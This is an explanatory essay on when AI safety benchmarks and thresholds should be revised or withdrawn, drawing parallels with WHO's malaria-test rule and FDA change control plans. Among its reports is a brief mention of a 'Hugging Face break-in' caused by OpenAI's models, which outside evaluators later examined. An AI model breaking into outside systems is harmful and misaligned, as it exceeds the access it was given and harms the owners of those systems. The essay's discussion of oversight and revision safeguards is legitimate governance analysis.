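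Using one model for both jobs also creates a risk that the scores can't show. GPT-5.4-mini may write requests that it easily recognises as harmful and rarely produce the ones it would misjudge. Naphade acknowledges that relying on a single judge may have introduced bias. The human checks would help, but users can skip them to run the update unattended.

Harder prompts aren't necessarily better. If each update makes the prompts harder, a model that never changes will seem less safe after each one. Naphade nevertheless treats the lower scores as a sign that the automatic method works. Because every category gets the same number of prompts, a new law can also change the overall score, even if nobody ever makes the request it forbids.

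To limit the drift, an indicator's owners could keep a fixed set of old answers and have each new judge mark them again, with people marking a sample too. At every update, they could rerun the previous prompts on current models, as Naphade did once, and report old and new categories separately. Using the same model to write the prompts for several updates would also help, although companies eventually withdraw their models.

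### When to withdraw a benchmark

Sometimes a benchmark isn't worth repairing. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for deprecating a benchmark, which means announcing that people should stop using all or part of it on current and future models. The paper lists seven reasons to consider doing this.

| Criterion | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|
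| Saturation | Scores are so close to the maximum that further gains mean little |
| Contamination | Models have memorised test items |
| Statistical bias | One type of answer dominates, so a model can score well by always giving it |
| Many annotation errors | Wrong answers or labels (one review found errors in 57% of the MMLU virology questions it analysed) |
| Task obsolescence | The task no longer matters, such as unscrambling words to test a reasoning model |
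| Invalidated assumptions | The test simplifies too much, such as finding one fact in a long text when real uses combine several |
| Semantic drift | Words or labels have changed their meaning |

The list contains no numerical limits. San Joaquin and colleagues compare it to case law, where precedents build up over time. This keeps the list flexible, but two careful reviewers could easily disagree about whether to drop a benchmark with errors in 10% of its questions.

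The procedure has three phases. In the assessment phase, reviewers regularly check which parts of the benchmark still work, and anyone affected can appeal. They then write a report that names the version, gives the reasons and a timetable, suggests alternatives and explains how to interpret old results. Finally, they notify users through the channels where the benchmark first appeared, and directly contact those whose evaluations may no longer be valid. Catalogues should mark the benchmark much as journals mark retracted articles, but archives and researchers should still be able to use it.

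A partial deprecation removes or corrects the faulty components and keeps the rest under a new version number. San Joaquin and colleagues think this usually suits contamination and statistical bias, because owners can remove leaked items or rebalance the answers. Obsolete tasks and invalidated assumptions generally need full deprecation, because correcting individual questions would not make the test relevant. For annotation errors, the choice between partial and full deprecation depends on how many there are.

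The sample reports apply an invented procedure to real flaws. One report withdraws part of SWE-bench, the larger collection of programming problems behind SWE-bench Verified. Reviewers had flagged tests that might reject valid solutions in 61.1% of the problems they examined. The report gives users six months to move to SWE-bench Verified and states that old results are no longer valid for comparison. OpenAI later found faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified too, so a replacement needs the same regular assessment as the benchmark it replaces.

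Their other sample report, for a smaller version called SWE-bench Lite, keeps more of the old series by having users exclude the withdrawn problems and reassess models on the rest. Suppose a model solved 150 of 300 problems, and the owners later withdraw 60, of which it had solved 18. Its revised score is 132 out of 240, or 55%, which can be calculated without rerunning the model. But if the developer published only the original 50%, the revised score could be anywhere from 37.5% to 62.5%.

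## What should trigger a revision, and who should decide?

San Joaquin and colleagues propose a deprecation procedure with regular checks, but it sets no date or score at which anyone has to act. If nobody settles the timing beforehand, an indicator's owners can put off a revision for as long as the old figures suit them. They could instead commit to a review on a set date, after a specified event, or when a measurement passes a limit.

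| Trigger | Example | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Review the test every 12 months | Slow changes that nobody measures | The indicator may fail just after a review |
| Event | Review the test whenever a model gains internet access | Sudden, visible changes | Someone has to notice the event, which may itself be the harm |
| Measured limit | Replace the test when it misses more than 5% of cases | Failures that someone can count | Measuring costs money, and the limit can go out of date |

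AI can change too quickly for yearly reviews. For example, a review of ExploitBench one year after publication would have come eight months after a model reached the maximum score. A review triggered by an event would have worked better for the UK AI Security Institute, which had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models. If every stronger model had automatically triggered a review of that decision, the institute would have had to reconsider it before the July exercise.

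### The 5% rule for malaria tests

Malaria programmes have one of the clearest measured limits. Most rapid tests for *Plasmodium falciparum*, the deadliest malaria parasite, detect a protein called HRP2 in the blood. Some parasites have lost the gene for this protein. They still make people ill, but the test comes out negative unless it reacts to HRP3, a similar protein that many of them also lack.

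Using the test also contributes to its failure. Health workers mostly treat people who test positive, so parasites that the test can't detect are more likely to survive and spread. This can't be the whole explanation, because Watson, Tran and colleagues (2025) note in *Global risk of selection and spread of Plasmodium falciparum histidine-rich protein 2* that such parasites also emerged in parts of Peru that had never relied on HRP2 tests.

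The WHO recommends a change of test when deletions hide more than 5% of cases. WHO's *Surveillance template protocol for pfhrp2/pfhrp3 gene deletions, second edition* (2024) defines the share as

share missed = falciparum patients with a gene deletion and a negative HRP2 test ÷ all confirmed falciparum patients with symptoms

The share of parasites with a deletion can be much higher than this, because a patient may also carry ordinary parasites, or the test may react to HRP3. Watson and colleagues describe a survey in the Democratic Republic of Congo that found deletions in 6.4% of samples from people without symptoms. A later study of patients with symptoms in the same regions found none. Anyone who applied the 5% limit to the first figure would have replaced a working test.

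The limit comes from comparing HRP2 tests with tests for another protein, pLDH, which detect parasites with the deletions but have been less sensitive overall. At around 5%, HRP2 tests may start to miss more patients because of deletions than pLDH tests miss because of their lower sensitivity.

### How sure does a country have to be?

A survey covers only a sample of patients, so the rule also needs a standard of proof. WHO suggests testing 30 confirmed patients at each of 10 clinics in a province or similar area. A statistical model then estimates the probability that the true share is above 5%, allowing for the fact that patients at the same clinic tend to be alike. If this probability is at least 0.95 in any one area, the whole country should switch. If it is lower everywhere, the country keeps its tests and repeats the survey within two years.

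As a simplified calculation, suppose that the 300 patients are independent and that every possible share is equally likely beforehand. If deletions hide 18 of the 300 cases (6%), the probability that the true share is above 5% is about 82%, so the country doesn't switch. If they hide 24 (8%), the probability is about 99%, so it switches. A province where the true share is 6% will therefore usually keep its tests. WHO accepts this, and chose the sample size to give at least an 80% chance of a switch when the true share is 10%.

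The formula that Bilinski and colleagues used for COVID-19 warnings justifies waiting for a probability of 95% if an unnecessary switch does 19 times as much harm as a necessary one does good. That ratio is high, but when deletions hide about 5% of cases, even a necessary switch does little good because the replacement misses about as many patients. Where deletions hide 20% of cases, a survey of this size will almost always trigger the rule.

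The standard has changed once already. Cunningham (2025), in *Responding to threat of pfhrp2/3 deletions*, explains that the original protocol required 37 patients per clinic and tested whether the share was above or below 5%. The new protocol tests only whether it is above. WHO published the change in a numbered second edition, so a country can tell which standard its survey used.

### What countries did with the rule

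Eritrea acted before a standard protocol existed. Clinics had reported false negative results, and in 2015 investigators found no fault in the tests or in how people used them. *Major Threat to Malaria Control Programs by Plasmodium falciparum Lacking Histidine-Rich Protein* reports a follow-up survey of two hospitals in early 2016. The Ethiopian figures below come from *Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia*, and the other two surveys were presented alongside Cunningham's talk in April 2025.

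| Country | Confirmed patients | Hidden by deletions | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eritrea | 50 at two hospitals | 81% and 42% | Withdrew HRP2 tests in 2016 |
| Ethiopia | Several sites near the borders with Sudan and Eritrea | 9.7% | Adopted other tests |
| South Sudan | 579 at ten sites | 0.35% | No switch |
| Kenya | 2,296 positive on at least one test, in ten counties | Below 1% | No switch; repeat in two years |

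Fifty patients were enough in Eritrea because the share was so far above any sensible limit. But the country had no good replacement. Mihreteab, Anderson and colleagues report in *Epidemiology of mutant Plasmodium falciparum parasites lacking histidine-rich protein 2/3 genes* (2021) that clinics without microscopes had to treat people for malaria on suspicion alone for six months. The final arrangement, which uses two tests in sequence, was not in place until 2018.

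A survey in 2019 found that 7.6% of Eritrean samples lacked both genes, so HRP2 tests were still unsuitable. The share was far below the 2016 figures, but the two hospitals from the first survey had too few patients to contribute any samples. Mihreteab and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the fall came from withdrawing the tests.

The two decisions to keep the old tests rest on weaker data than the table suggests. In Kenya, 65 people tested negative for HRP2 but positive for pLDH. Laboratories received samples from 56 of them, and about two thirds of these were unusable. Even if deletions had caused all 65 results, HRP2 tests would have missed only 2.8% of infections across the ten counties for that reason, but WHO's rule applies to each area separately. One county had 13 of these results among 342 people tested. If 45% of those people were infected, as in the whole survey, that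 would be about 8% of infections. The county is probably still below WHO's limit, because many of the conflicting results came from other malaria species, but the 2.8% figure for all ten counties doesn't prove this.

In South Sudan, delays made the survey teams miss the seasonal peak, and one site found only 23 patients who were positive for pLDH. If 5% of such patients had deletions, there would be a 31% chance of finding none in a sample of 23. The country as a whole was well below the limit, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04% to 1.24%.

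### A limit needs a next step

By late 2025, three countries had switched to other tests, but Watson and colleagues found four more at high risk that had not. Switching was difficult partly because manufacturers had not scaled up production of alternatives, and WHO had not prequalified any test that combined pLDH detection of *falciparum* with detection of the other common species. Prequalification is the quality approval that lets public health programmes buy a product. A country could therefore exceed the limit and have no suitable test to switch to. WHO (2026) announced that it had prequalified three alternative tests on 14 April 2026.

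Better alternatives also undermine the reason for choosing 5%. Suppose the replacement misses 50 of every 1,000 patients whom an HRP2 test would have detected. Switching then detects more patients once deletions cause HRP2 tests to miss more than 50 per 1,000, or 5%. If a new product misses only 10, that threshold falls to 1%. Cunningham expects tests that detect both proteins to remove the loss of sensitivity, so that the choice would depend on their extra cost. WHO still gave 5% as the limit in April 2026, which may be reasonable while the new tests are scarce, but the limit needs its own review date.

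AI benchmarks could use similar limits. For example, the owner of a safety benchmark could agree to replace it once half of the leading models score above 95%, or once a judge finds that 10% of real requests fit none of the benchmark's categories. These numbers are invented, and nobody has worked out a break-even point for AI tests like the one behind the malaria rule. The owner would also need a replacement ready, since a new benchmark can take months to build.

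### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a related problem with medical AI. A company may want to retrain its X-ray-reading program every few months, but a full application for each new version would take a lot of work. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets the company submit its plans for future changes when it submits the product.

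According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan describes the intended modifications and the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and assesses their impact. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make the changes it covers without a new application each time. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) adds that some modifications still require a new submission.

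In an invented example, a company has a program that detects collapsed lungs and plans to retrain it on images from new scanners. The company commits to releasing the new version only if it finds at least 92% of collapsed lungs in a set of images not used in training, and at least 90% among patients without a chest tube. The FDA agrees to these thresholds before anyone knows how the new version will perform. If it finds only 88% among patients without a chest tube, the company can't then decide that this is good enough. If the company wants the program to detect tumours as well, which the plan doesn't mention, it has to apply again.

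These plans govern changes to a product, but the same arrangement could work for changes to a test. A regulator or an independent panel could approve the conditions under which a company may replace a benchmark and the method for linking old scores to new ones. The company could then make routine replacements quickly. It would still need permission for unforeseen changes, which are likely to be common in AI.

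### Why so few developers update their benchmarks

A trigger achieves little if nobody is responsible for acting on it. Li and colleagues interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxic language. Only one regularly updated his benchmark, while the other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to.

They knew that their benchmarks could go out of date. One mentioned bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic as a recent change in harmful online content. Another described having to catch up with online communities that kept finding ways around safeguards. Their reasons for leaving the benchmarks alone were practical:

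- Updating takes time and money, and brings little reward.
- One developer had meant to maintain his benchmark but never learned whether anyone used it, so he saw little reason to continue.
- Another needed new data about mental health, which were hard to obtain.

The one developer who updated his benchmark expected published prompts to end up in training data quickly, so he estimated an expiry date for each dataset and treated updates as recurring work. The advantage of a date trigger like this is that it doesn't need feedback from users.

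Developers in industry told Li and colleagues that their companies rely on internal evaluations instead of published benchmarks. Staff constantly update these evaluations using attempts to break the model, complaints and records of real use. They probably keep up with new risks better than published benchmarks do, but companies rarely share them, so outsiders can't tell whether a change made a test more accurate or just easier to pass.

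The study is too small to show how common any of this is. Even if the five were a random sample, a result of one in five would fit a true share anywhere from under 1% to about 72%. In fact, the researchers found them mainly through professional contacts and social media, and the findings depend on what people said about their own work. The reasons are more useful than the count. If developers stop because they hear nothing from users, a public body could help fairly cheaply by collecting reports of who uses each benchmark and where it fails. Li and colleagues suggest the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for this role, and want academics and companies to agree on when a benchmark should be updated or retired.

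### Who can change the tests now?

For the most capable models, the developer mostly decides. Version 2 of Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required a full assessment when a model showed gains equivalent to a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or after six months of accumulated improvements from further training and better use of the model. The chief executive and a designated officer proposed changes to the policy, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, centers on published risk reports and plans for future safety work.

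OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 edition, an internal group advises the company's leadership on whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in, which OpenAI's models had caused, triggered that revision, and OpenAI was again writing its own rules.

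The European Union has more formal triggers. Companies can sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories evaluate their models at points they define beforehand, for example by time or by the amount of training compute. They review their safety framework at least once a year, and earlier if they have reason to think it no longer works. They have to record what they changed and why, and send the new version to the EU's AI Office. The code doesn't require the office to approve a change before it takes effect.

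The Act itself gives the EU power over some indicators. San Joaquin and colleagues point out that Article 51 lets it add to the benchmarks that help decide which models pose systemic risk. They suggest that the AI Office could also publish lists of benchmarks that companies should no longer use to test for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons. A company selling a model in the EU would then have to correct its published results within a set time.

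NIST has less authority because it isn't a regulator. Its draft AI 800-2 (2026) offers practices for running automated benchmarks and reporting the results. The draft can help people judge whether a company ran a test well, but it doesn't give anyone the power to refuse a change of test or threshold.

Outside evaluators can choose their own tests, and METR revised its time horizons without asking any developer. But evaluators depend on companies for access to unreleased models and internal records. OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and it chose the dates that METR and Redwood Research examined after the Hugging Face break-in. Such evaluators can advise a company to change a threshold but can't require it to.

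### Can a company be trusted to revise its own limits?

The main objection to revision is that a company could loosen its limits just as it is about to exceed them. Anthropic's policy committed it to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, until version 3.0 removed that commitment. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if one developer stopped while others continued with weaker protections, the world could end up less safe.

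That argument may be correct. If the company with the best safeguards stops for a year and its customers move to a competitor with worse ones, total deployment risk could rise. A commitment also provides little protection if it is so expensive that no company will keep it.

But the argument has nothing to do with whether an indicator tracks risk. Anthropic changed what it would do after a bad result, and it didn't justify the change by showing that its tests had become inaccurate or that a threshold was in the wrong place. The WHO changed its statistical test for malaria surveys, but a country that fails the new test still has to replace its diagnostics. Correcting a test while keeping the consequence of failing it is much easier to defend than leaving the test alone and removing the consequence.

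The competitive pressure was also foreseeable, so Anthropic could have written an exception into the original commitment. OpenAI's 2025 framework has one, which lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. People at least know in advance when the limit might move. But OpenAI decides whether the conditions apply, and it will usually be able to find a competitor whose safeguards look worse.

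### Which safeguards would help?

Fixing triggers beforehand makes it harder to time a revision for convenience. A malaria programme that dislikes the cost of new tests can't easily raise the limit from 5% to 10% after its survey, because the WHO set the limit before anyone knew the result. But the programme could still avoid the result by not doing the survey. Kenya's staff listed funding among their main difficulties, and a company could underfund a test in the same way. A deadline can prevent this if missing it has a consequence, such as requiring the company to treat the model as dangerous until the test is complete.

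Published reasons let others check whether a revision corrects a measurement or removes an obligation. Outsiders can argue about Anthropic's change only because the company published its reasons, but publication alone didn't give anyone the power to stop the change.

San Joaquin and colleagues want a review board of outside experts to take part in decisions to withdraw a benchmark. They think government agencies, industry groups or public-interest organisations should be able to start the process, partly because AI companies have little incentive to retire tests that make their models look good. Benchmark developers may also resist withdrawal to protect their reputations, and some have abandoned their benchmarks, leaving nobody to withdraw them.

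Outsiders have interests too. An industry group might withdraw a benchmark on which its members do badly, and an official might keep an obsolete one to avoid criticism. San Joaquin and colleagues therefore ask for extra transparency when a third party withdraws a benchmark, and for a right of appeal. Appeals should have a named contact and a deadline, and the person appealing should be able to propose withdrawing only part of the test. The deadline matters because a four-month appeal could outlast a benchmark like ExploitBench.

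A company could immediately lower the score at which it adds safeguards and explain the change afterwards, but need outside approval to raise that score. Waiting for a panel before lowering it only delays the protection. Requiring approval to raise it also slows the company down, but a mistake there could harm people who had no say in the decision.

The kind of change a company is making won't always be obvious. Replacing a saturated biology quiz with a long laboratory task could make the limit stricter or looser, depending on where the company sets the new threshold. Running both tests on the same models for a while would help a panel find out. If a model counts as dangerous under the old rules but safe under the new ones, the company should have to explain why before the new rules take effect.
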